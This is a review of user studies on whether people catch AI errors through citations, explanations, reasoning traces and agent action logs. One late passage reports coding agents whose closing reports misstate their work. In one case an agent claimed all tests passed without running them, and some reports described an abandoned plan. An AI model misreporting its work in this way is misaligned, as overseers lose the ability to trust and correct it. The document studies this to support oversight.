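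Passages seem to be a good substitute for a full source when the claim is simple, but a short passage can omit what the reader needs. For lists and summaries, accuracy was somewhat higher with the whole article than with passages, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

These readers caught far more errors than the people who clicked Theta's links. They knew their job was to check the answers, and some errors were obvious once they looked, such as a study described as Canadian that took place in Scotland. Theta's users had to decide for themselves whether to check and then find a single fact on a whole web page. Putting the relevant passage beside the claim would remove some of that work.

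Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested citations that were closer to an agent's own record. Their chatbot analysed visits to an online shop and linked each figure in its answer to the filters and calculations that had produced it. In two experiments, each with 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis, participants saw claims with these citations, with program code or with no explanation.

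In the first experiment, every claim was correct. On a scale from −3 to +3, people rated the claims' accuracy at 0.93 with no explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with citations. Code raised the ratings almost as much as citations did, although 17 of the 30 people who saw it had little or no programming experience. Citations improved people's understanding of what the chatbot had done, but code did not reliably do so. Code may have raised the ratings partly by reassuring people, but its printed results also let them check the figures.

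In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong. People rated these claims as less accurate with citations than with code or no explanation, but the interface had marked the wrong claims in red and highlighted the conflicting figure. The result shows that people respond to a warning with evidence attached, but not that they would have found the errors from the citations alone.

Professional experience doesn't guarantee that people check citations. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of false references in academic papers, surveyed researchers about their habits. Of 94 authors, 39 said they copied reference entries without checking them. Of 75 researchers who used AI, 13 said they cited papers it suggested without reading them, although 31 said they encountered invented citations often or very often. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly. These are small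 groups describing their own habits, but people seem more likely to understate such lapses than to invent them.

Checking is harder still in the long reports that research agents write. Ding and colleagues used three-sentence answers, Kim and colleagues kept theirs under 180 words, and Law and colleagues showed one citation for each statement. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations per answer checked at least one during the session, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one, but the first group also had five times as many citations to check.

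## What explanations and reasoning traces do to error detection

An explanation or reasoning trace is an argument and can simply persuade users, as the explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues did. It is most likely to help users catch errors when it contains something they can check.

### Early experiments

Researchers hoped that explanations would let a person and an AI make better decisions together than either could alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier experiments had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the pair. In that situation, anything that makes people defer to the AI raises accuracy, even an explanation with no content.

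The researchers therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

Language models let researchers compare the effect of showing people an argument with the effect of showing them the evidence behind it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half true and half false. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool others. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 188 words each. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, which the model had written from the same ten paragraphs. Its verdict was right for 78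 per cent of the claims.

The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures. They count a person as accepting ChatGPT's verdict whenever the person's answer matched it, even in the groups that never saw the verdict.

| | Claim only | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accuracy overall | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| User accuracy when ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
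| User accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| d′ | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Criterion | −0.15 | −0.35 | −0.76 |

People were almost equally accurate overall with explanations and with passages, but much faster with explanations, taking 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, people with explanations did worse than people who had only the claim. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they rarely noticed anything wrong.

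People who read the explanations told right verdicts from wrong ones better than people who saw only the claims, so the explanations carried some information. Their d′ was slightly lower than that of people who read passages, but with 16 people in each group, this could easily be chance. The larger difference was in the criterion, with people who read explanations much more willing to agree with ChatGPT.

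If people kept accepting and rejecting verdicts at these rates, they would be more accurate overall with explanations than with passages whenever the AI was right more than about 70 per cent of the time, even though they would accept more of its errors.

Si and colleagues gave a fifth group of 16 people both the passages and an explanation, with citations linking the two. These people relied less on wrong explanations than those who had only the explanation, but they were no more accurate than those who had only the passages.

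### Whether the reader can verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. It doesn't have to reveal how the AI reached the answer. An argument invented afterwards would be enough if the reader could check it, so a reasoning trace can be unfaithful and still be useful for a single decision.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze, in which an AI says there is a way to the exit and draws the path. As in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the person only has to see whether the path crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick. The AI does the slow search and the person quickly checks the result, so the pair can do well even if the AI is often wrong.

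Even this check can prove only that the maze has a solution, because an invalid path doesn't rule out a valid one. A small change to the question can also make the same explanation useless. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, a path to its chosen exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, a complete list of the day's train fares can show which is cheapest, but an argument for one fare can't.

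An agent's explanation can let users check its arithmetic without showing whether the inputs are right. Suppose an agent reports that a trip for two costs £216, made up of two tickets at £61 each and a hotel room at £94. Anyone who added the figures would notice if the agent had written £206. But if the agent had taken the ticket price from Saturday's page by mistake, it would have added two tickets at £38 each to the £94 room and reported £170. The addition would still be correct, so the user could find the error only by checking the ticket price against the page.

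A medical forecast allows much less checking. An AI might predict that a patient will return to hospital within a month because the patient is 80, lives alone and has had two recent admissions. A doctor can confirm all three facts without learning whether the prediction is right, since many such patients stay well. The outcome also depends partly on things nobody yet knows, such as whether the patient will have a fall. Fok and Weld call this irreducible uncertainty, and no explanation can remove it.

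An explanation of an AI's prediction can still expose a serious mistake. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such cases are too rare to help much. An AI often makes a wrong decision for a plausible reason, which gives the reader nothing to object to. It can also make a right decision for a bad reason, and a reader who spots the flaw may then reject a correct answer. Even a reader who avoids that error has to solve the problem from scratch.

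To support the theory, they list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification, and the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In three more, the pair did better, but also did so without explanations. In the remaining five, the only clear successes, the explanation let people verify the answer. These five include the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues and two trivia or Wikipedia question-answering tasks.

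This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, and it is not always obvious which explanations count as verifiable. For example, they count a written rationale as verifiable in a trivia game but not in a logic test. The theory would be stronger if someone classified the explanations first and then predicted which would work.

### Reasoning traces on problems too hard to check

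The theory suggests that a reasoning trace should do little for someone who cannot check the steps. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people in roughly that position. They gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an argument, but most could not have solved the problems.

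Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw one addition: the model's raw reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, a separately written argument that the answer was right (a one-sided explanation), or arguments for and against it (a two-sided explanation). d′ and the criterion are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

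| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Raw reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the raw reasoning trace raised their acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 percentage points but barely changed their acceptance of wrong ones (54.0 per cent, compared with 54.2). For the raw trace, these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade without informing, by making people accept more answers whether or not they are right. d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was slightly higher with the raw trace than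 with the two-sided explanation, although the paper describes the two-sided explanation as the only display that improved this ability.

The figures can't establish that traces help, either. Each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so each d′ has a margin of error of about ±0.36. The difference in d′ between the raw trace and the answer alone is 0.42, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, which is compatible with a substantial benefit from the trace or with none. That calculation treats every judgment as independent, which makes the interval too narrow if some people were generally more trusting than others.

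People's opinions of the displays were a poor guide to how well the displays worked. People said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the raw trace. But a different model had written the one-sided explanation after DeepSeek R1 answered, so it could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answer.

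People accepted 86.7 per cent of answers when they called the raw trace helpful and 35.6 per cent when they called it unhelpful. Their judgments were right 55.8 per cent of the time when they called the trace helpful and 66.7 per cent when they called it unhelpful. A confusing trace may have served as a warning. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so they may also have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

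### Arguments on both sides

People accepted a smaller share of wrong answers with the two-sided explanation than with any other display in this experiment. They accepted 46.9 per cent with it and 58.0 per cent with the one-sided explanation. This difference was statistically significant in a regression that allowed for differences between people and between problems (p = 0.017), but not in a simpler comparison of the two percentages. People's criterion for accepting an answer was almost the same as with no explanation, so the second argument seems to have offset the persuasive effect of the first.

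Si and colleagues had tried a similar idea, with ChatGPT arguing both that a claim was true and that it was false. This also reduced reliance on wrong explanations, but people were no more accurate overall than with passages. However, people who saw one explanation also saw ChatGPT's verdict, while people who saw both arguments did not, and removing the verdict alone could have reduced reliance. Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the AI's answer on the screen in every group.

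Two-sided explanations probably help most when the argument for the wrong side is visibly bad. One true claim in the experiment by Si and colleagues was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Asked to refute it, ChatGPT wrote that more than one spacecraft must have visited because there were proposals for future missions. It also wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim that it has more than 13. Anyone who reads that closely will side with the claim, even without knowing anything about Neptune.

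The objections to a correct maths answer can be much harder to assess. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the argument against a correct answer listed slips that someone might have made, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve a result, but did not identify any that the model had made. A reader who can't do the calculation learns only that mistakes are possible, which is true of every answer.

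Such objections might even mislead people who know the subject. On problems that people said they could answer immediately, they judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0 per cent of the time with no explanation and 61.5 per cent of the time with a two-sided one. These subgroups are small, so the difference may be chance. On problems that people thought they might solve given time, they were most accurate with the two-sided explanation, at 64.0 per cent, compared with 47.4 per cent when they saw only the answer.

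The better choice between a raw trace and a two-sided explanation also depends on how often the AI is right. When half the answers were wrong, people judged about 60 per cent of them correctly with either display. If people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would have judged 72 per cent correctly with the trace and 66 per cent with the two-sided explanation. But they would still have caught more of the wrong answers with the two-sided explanation (53 per cent against 46). The two-sided explanation is therefore a reasonable choice where accepting a wrong answer does serious harm, but a poor one where most of the harm comes from rejecting correct answers.

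### Finding the faulty step

A user who suspects an error also needs to find it, and the layout of the reasoning can affect that search. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six layouts on 50 people recruited from university classes. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts from several documents, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the reasoning. The researchers planted a single error in some of the texts and left the others correct. Participants named a step as faulty, said there was no error, or said they couldn't tell.

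In the table, "plan-and-solve" means the model states a plan and then carries it out. "Least-to-most" breaks the problem into smaller questions, and "buffer of thoughts" applies a general template from earlier problems. "Several attempts" shows reasoning from repeated runs, along with the majority answer. The column for finding the faulty step covers only cases where the participant named a step.

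| Layout | Preferred overall, of 50 people | Noticed a planted error | Found the faulty step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Plan-and-solve | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Least-to-most | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| Buffer of thoughts | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
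| Several attempts | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |

With plain step-by-step text, people who named a step as the error were right 95.5 per cent of the time, and people raised false alarms on 7.7 per cent of correct texts. With plan-and-solve, the most popular layout, the figures were 57.1 and 19.2 per cent. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer layouts that make them worse at checking.

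The evidence for worse checking is uneven. The gap in finding the faulty step is too large to dismiss easily, even with so few cases. The difference in false alarms is two cases against five, which could easily be due to chance. The layout made almost no difference to whether people noticed that something was wrong, since they did so at least 91 per cent of the time with all six layouts. The d′ for noticing an error was 2.81 for plain text and 2.60 for plan-and-solve.

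The evidence about preference is weaker still. People preferred plan-and-solve to plain text by 13 votes to 11, but they said they would rely on plain text more than on any other layout, and most often chose it as the one that made errors easiest to detect. Their preferences were partly sound, since least-to-most received the most votes for showing where the reasoning went wrong, and people using it found the faulty step in 19 of 21 cases.

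The planted errors probably made the task easier than real checking. Each faulty text contained exactly one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and the researchers had confirmed that a reader could locate it. The texts averaged about four steps, and people were asked to look for a mistake. Users who skim a long trace without suspecting an error are unlikely to reach a detection rate above 90 per cent.

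The mix of errors also differed between layouts. On the questions that drew on several documents, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the least-to-most and buffer-of-thoughts versions. GPT-5 wrote a separate text for each layout, so the texts differed in wording and length too. A planned layout may be harder to check because, if the model mentions a wrong figure in the plan and again when it carries out the plan, the reader could mark either place as the error.

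### When a trace is easier to understand

A better interface might make long traces more useful. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built one that uses a second model to divide a reasoning trace into phases, such as defining the problem or checking the answer, and summarise each phase. Users can open a phase to read the original text. The researchers tested two versions, one with nested blocks and one with a timeline, against the raw trace.

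Each of the 18 participants used all three displays, each on a different problem. They wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the new displays, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for the raw trace. They also found the work less demanding with the nested blocks. One participant compared the raw trace to a book without chapters. Seventeen of the 18 preferred one of the new displays.

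Neither the nested blocks nor the timeline made participants better at judging the answer. Seventeen people judged it correctly with the raw trace, 17 with the nested blocks and 16 with the timeline. Felder and colleagues attribute this to the problems being easy. One problem asks how many clips a girl sells altogether if she sells them to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The answer, 72, is easy to work out without looking at the trace.

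The experiment therefore can't show whether the displays would help with harder problems. It does show that understanding a model's strategy is different from knowing whether its answer is right. A user who reads in a summary that the model spent most of its effort on verification might feel reassured, even though the model could have repeated the same mistake at every check. The summaries were also written by a model, so users are reading a model's account of a model's reasoning trace.

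### Missing steps and confident wording

Some flaws in reasoning are much harder to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound. In the rest, they removed an important step, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that was not in the picture or the description. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

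| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | d′ | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 2.22 |

The d′ column compares each flaw with sound reasoning, using the share of readers who reported an error. Readers were about half as good at detecting a missing step as at detecting the other two flaws. A contradiction or an invented detail is visible in the text, but to notice a missing step, readers have to work out what should be there. Some readers may also have noticed the missing step but thought it too obvious to need stating.

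Missing steps are also common in practice. Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models on the same kind of task and found omissions in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of it, far more often than contradictions or invented details. When reasoning omits a step, every sentence in it can still be true and consistent with the others.

Readers trusted the model less when its reasoning was flawed, but only if they noticed the flaw. Those who noticed one rated the model's trustworthiness at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it gave a rating of 3.12, almost the same as readers of sound reasoning.

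Whether people liked the verdict also affected how often they reported errors. When the verdict matched the moral label in the researchers' data set, readers reported errors in 4 per cent of sound reasoning and in 31 to 55 per cent of flawed reasoning, depending on the flaw. When it did not match, they reported errors in 27 per cent of sound reasoning and 48 to 82 per cent of flawed reasoning. Disagreement seems to have made them more likely to report errors but no better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. Some of their complaints about sound reasoning may have been fair, since someone who thinks a verdict is wrong has grounds to doubt the argument for it.

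The researchers also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. When it used cautious words such as "might" and "perhaps", 50.4 per cent of readers reported an error, compared with 47.0 per cent for the original wording and 40.5 per cent for confident phrases such as "without doubt". Average trust was 2.70 for both the original and the confident wording, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the drop in error reports between them.

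Park and colleagues describe this drop as confident language suppressing scrutiny, but the averages appear to include sound reasoning as well as flawed, since readers reported errors in about 58 per cent of the flawed texts, more than the average for any of the three tone groups. Part of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms, which would suggest a shift in the criterion, with readers needing stronger evidence before reporting an error. That would still be a practical risk, because those readers would also miss more real errors.

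Like people, the six models that Park and colleagues tested as checkers were worse at detecting missing steps (30 to 68 per cent) than contradictions (70 to 94 per cent). Their detection of missing steps depended heavily on the prompt. It was 31 per cent with a general request to look for errors and 79 per cent with a prompt that listed the possible kinds of flaw, with false alarms on 20 per cent of sound texts in both cases. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90 per cent, but caused false alarms on half of the sound texts. The researchers did not test whether human readers would also find more missing steps if told what to look for.

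## What happens when people review an agent's action trace

An action trace includes material from outside the model, such as screenshots, while a reasoning trace does not. People who review an action trace could therefore find errors that the model repeats in its reasoning.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether reviewing an action trace helps people find an agent's mistakes. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, on Magentic-UI, Microsoft's prototype web agent. The participants all worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents, so they were probably better at finding mistakes than most users.

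### Pizza, recipes and aquarium passes

Magentic-UI splits the screen in two. One side shows the task, the plan, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions and the final answer, all as text. The other side shows the browser, live while the agent works and as a series of screenshots afterwards. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. Users can edit the plan before the agent starts and take over the browser at any time.

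In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once, since people often want to do something else while an agent works. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in an online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Among the attempts that finished, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers were wrong.

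The agent's most common aquarium error was to guess the youth price when it could not find it, which it did in six attempts. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. This was partly because the aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price.

The one failed pizza order shows the difference between narrated and recorded provenance. The user had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The text trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the user believed it. The cart in the browser held only two. Comparing the two sides of the screen would have exposed the error, but the text gave the user no reason to compare them.

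These figures describe what the agent and the user achieved together. Everyone had a trace, so the figures can't show whether it helped, but they do show that errors can remain even when experienced users have a full record. Several people looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd. One noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

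### How a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays for the second study. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. A specification display listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. The full trace was always available.

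Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged the agent's finished runs. Each display came with three questions, two of which the agent had answered incorrectly. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
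| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per answer | 390 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The ranking is only suggestive. Each display had its own questions, so question difficulty may explain some of the difference. Participants could also reply that there was insufficient information. The researchers accepted this reply for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 26-point gap between the flowchart and the specification would run from about −2 to 54 points.

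People's written explanations of their decisions are more informative. Six of the 12 justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. One believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

A reasonable process is good evidence that an agent's plan was sound. When an agent was asked for hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended, one participant correctly rejected its answer because it had never checked whether the reviewers had children. But many of an agent's errors happen while it carries out a good plan. The agent in the train example followed a sensible procedure but clicked on the wrong square, and a box labelled "choose date" would hide that mistake.

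A sensible-looking process can be weak evidence that an agent's answer is right. Suppose an agent is right 70 per cent of the time, and its process looks sensible in 95 per cent of right runs and 85 per cent of wrong ones. A user who sees a sensible process should then raise their estimate that the answer is right from 70 to only 72 per cent. The participants who accepted wrong answers seem to have given a sensible process far more weight than that.

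Four people also said they accepted wrong answers because the answers came with evidence. One said they could see the information they would have relied on themselves. Others did not open all the screenshots when several supported the same point.

Removing the process altogether isn't a good solution, because people also used it to find errors. Some found the specification confusing without it, and participants went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. People liked the full trace least on average, but the eight who also ranked the displays for checking put it first.

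### Faster and more confident, with no more errors caught

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the full trace with the list of requirements and assumptions. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and highlighted part of a screenshot. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong. People could use the browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

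The acceptance counts in the table are not in the paper, but its averages imply them.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Right answers accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
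| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People made two more correct judgements with the new display, both by accepting right answers. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

Participants caught errors about 41 seconds faster with the new display (Hedges' g = −0.65). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Participants' confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose by 0.85, the largest effect in the study.

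This rise matters because low confidence had been a useful sign that an answer might be wrong. With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, but with the new display they were slightly more confident when they accepted a wrong one. Double-checking only the answers they felt unsure about would have helped users with the ordinary trace but not with the new display.

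The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers made the display by hand from the agent's account in the trace, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. The new display therefore repeated some of the agent's mistakes in a more prominent and reassuring form.

With only 12 people, all of these effects are uncertain:

| | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
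|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when rejecting a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for time includes zero, so the faster error-finding could be due to chance. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it is based on 11 judgements per display, some probably from the same people.

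The interval for accuracy runs from roughly a 12-point loss to a 22-point gain. The paper calls this no meaningful improvement, which fairly describes the observed difference but doesn't show that the display has no effect. A gain of 15 percentage points would be useful, and this study could easily have missed it. For wrong answers alone, the observed difference is zero, with a margin of about 28 points either way. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in errors caught from 54 to 64 per cent, researchers would need about 375 judgements of wrong answers with each display, which is nearly 190 people at two per person.

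Letting participants use the browser freely may also have hidden a difference between the displays. Many redid the task themselves, which works equally well with either one. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, so 13 out of 24 is probably better than they would do at home.

Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check. Nine of the 12 participants checked items with a clear answer, such as arithmetic, but missed errors elsewhere in the process.

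### What a trace leaves out

A trace records what the agent did and what it received, so it has no entry for a page the agent never opened or an option it never considered. In the third study, every participant complained on at least one task that the agent had not been thorough enough. One participant could check particular facts, but said of the completeness of the search, "I can't really check that."

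The problem is most obvious when an agent reports that something doesn't exist. One agent was asked for the highest-rated Isabelle Adjani film under two hours long available from a particular streaming service. It answered that no film met the criteria, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. When asked for gyms near a New York park with fitness classes before 7 a.m., it found none, although there were three. Every line in the trace of such a search can be accurate, so the user has to think of somewhere else to look to find the error.

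Unstated assumptions are just as hard to see. The Seattle Aquarium has a separate price for residents of Washington state, who must tick a box to get it. The agent didn't tick the box, and so treated the family as out-of-state visitors. On the Seattle Children's Museum site, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. The page layout seems to have determined which assumption the agent made, and no step in the trace would state that assumption. Only two of the 12 people in the first study noticed the aquarium assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

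Omissions are easier to find when the user has a complete list of what the agent should have covered. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, comparing the log with the list of files showed which ones the agent had not opened. A web search has no such list. A display can list the agent's assumptions, as the specification did, but somebody first has to notice them, and in these studies the researchers did so by hand. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for automating this work, which tests whether a monitor can find important choices that an agent never brought to the user's attention and point to the evidence for them.

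Users who read only the agent's closing report miss much more. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares reports with logs from thousands of real coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions. Many of these omissions are unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a report that mentioned them all would be as long as the log. But some reports also included claims that matched no action in the log. In one, the agent claimed that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them.

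In the 2,327 sessions where the researchers could compare the plan, the log and the report, the report's sequence of actions tended to match the log when the agent had followed its plan. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead (ρ = 0.55). This is more troubling than how much the reports left out, because a user who finds the reported process reasonable may be approving a process that the agent abandoned. The measure is crude, because it sorts actions into six broad types and a typical report made only four claims. A report that follows the plan can also still be right about the result. Opening the log would correct a misleading report, but it wouldn't reveal a source that the agent had failed to search.

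### Editing the plan and watching each step

People might do better if they were involved while the agent worked, before an error could affect later steps. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent built on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking a flight, and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct or replace each action before the agent took it, and others could do both or neither.

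Neither kind of involvement made people better at judging what to trust. Their trust matched the quality of the plan about 50 per cent of the time and the correctness of the outcome about 65 per cent of the time, with almost no difference between the four groups. The published figures imply that people in the two groups that could not edit plans trusted about 87 per cent of both the sound plans and the flawed ones.

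The measure is somewhat harsh because it counted people as wrong for trusting a flawed plan, even though such a plan could still succeed. With no user involvement, the agent completed a credit-card payment correctly 78 per cent of the time from a plan that the researchers had graded as flawed.

The currency task was a clearer failure. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step. The software could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless someone split the step. In the groups that could not edit the plan, the task failed every time, yet 80 to 89 per cent of people trusted the plan. A tutorial had explained the rule, but the plan read well in plain English, and people had to remember the rule to see the problem.

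Letting people edit this plan raised the success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. But editing also damaged plans that had been fine, which is equivalent to rejecting right answers. On an alarm-setting task, the success rates were 95 and 89 per cent in the groups that left the plan alone, and 75 and 82 per cent in the groups that could edit it.

Watching each step helped most on the task involving a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. When people could correct each action, the success rate rose from 6 to 23 per cent with the original plan and from 3 to 22 per cent when they could edit it. Averaged over all six tasks, success ranged from 47 to 56 per cent across the four groups, with no reliable difference between them.

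People who took part in planning or execution were less confident about that stage and found the work more demanding, whereas the new display for Magentic-UI made people more confident. This may be because people notice what they don't know when they edit a plan, while a list of ticks shows them a judgment that has already been made.

GPT-3.5 was a weak model by later standards, so these success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The participants also spent imaginary money on somebody else's tasks and earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result. Because He and colleagues gave people control as well as information, the experiment can't isolate the effect of seeing the steps.

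Watching an agent live also demands attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on a split screen, with its written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants said they switched back and forth between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly.

### Pausing at each step in a spreadsheet

An agent that waits for the user avoids that problem. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built one for Microsoft Excel called Pista, which they describe in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. Pista pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, it shows the formula it used, the cells the formula reads and changes, and an explanation. The user can ask questions, correct that step alone, or create a second version and compare the results.

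Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, used Pista for one five-part financial task and an ordinary agent for another. The ordinary agent made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

| | Ordinary agent | Pista |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task parts completed | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Issues detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Average length of a prompt, in words | 27.6 | 12.9 |
| Depth of users' explanations (coded points) | 2.94 | 4.38 |

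People understood much more of what Pista had done. Their explanations covered more of its steps and formulas (p = 0.015), and they rated its changes as easier to identify. They could also correct it with shorter instructions by pointing to one step instead of describing the whole task again.

The evidence that they caught more errors is much weaker. The difference in issues detected was about six across all 16 sessions, and the paper reports no significance test for it. The count includes issues that Pista itself flagged. It also isn't adjusted for the number of mistakes each agent made, so if one agent made more, its users had more to find. People completed nearly the same share of the work with both agents.

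Participants said that Pista's pauses helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, which may well be true of particular errors. One said that going back through the steps revealed a result that would otherwise have been zero. But another trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues attribute the extra trust to careful checking. The remark also fits the reassurance hypothesis, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't measure whether people trusted right steps more than wrong ones.

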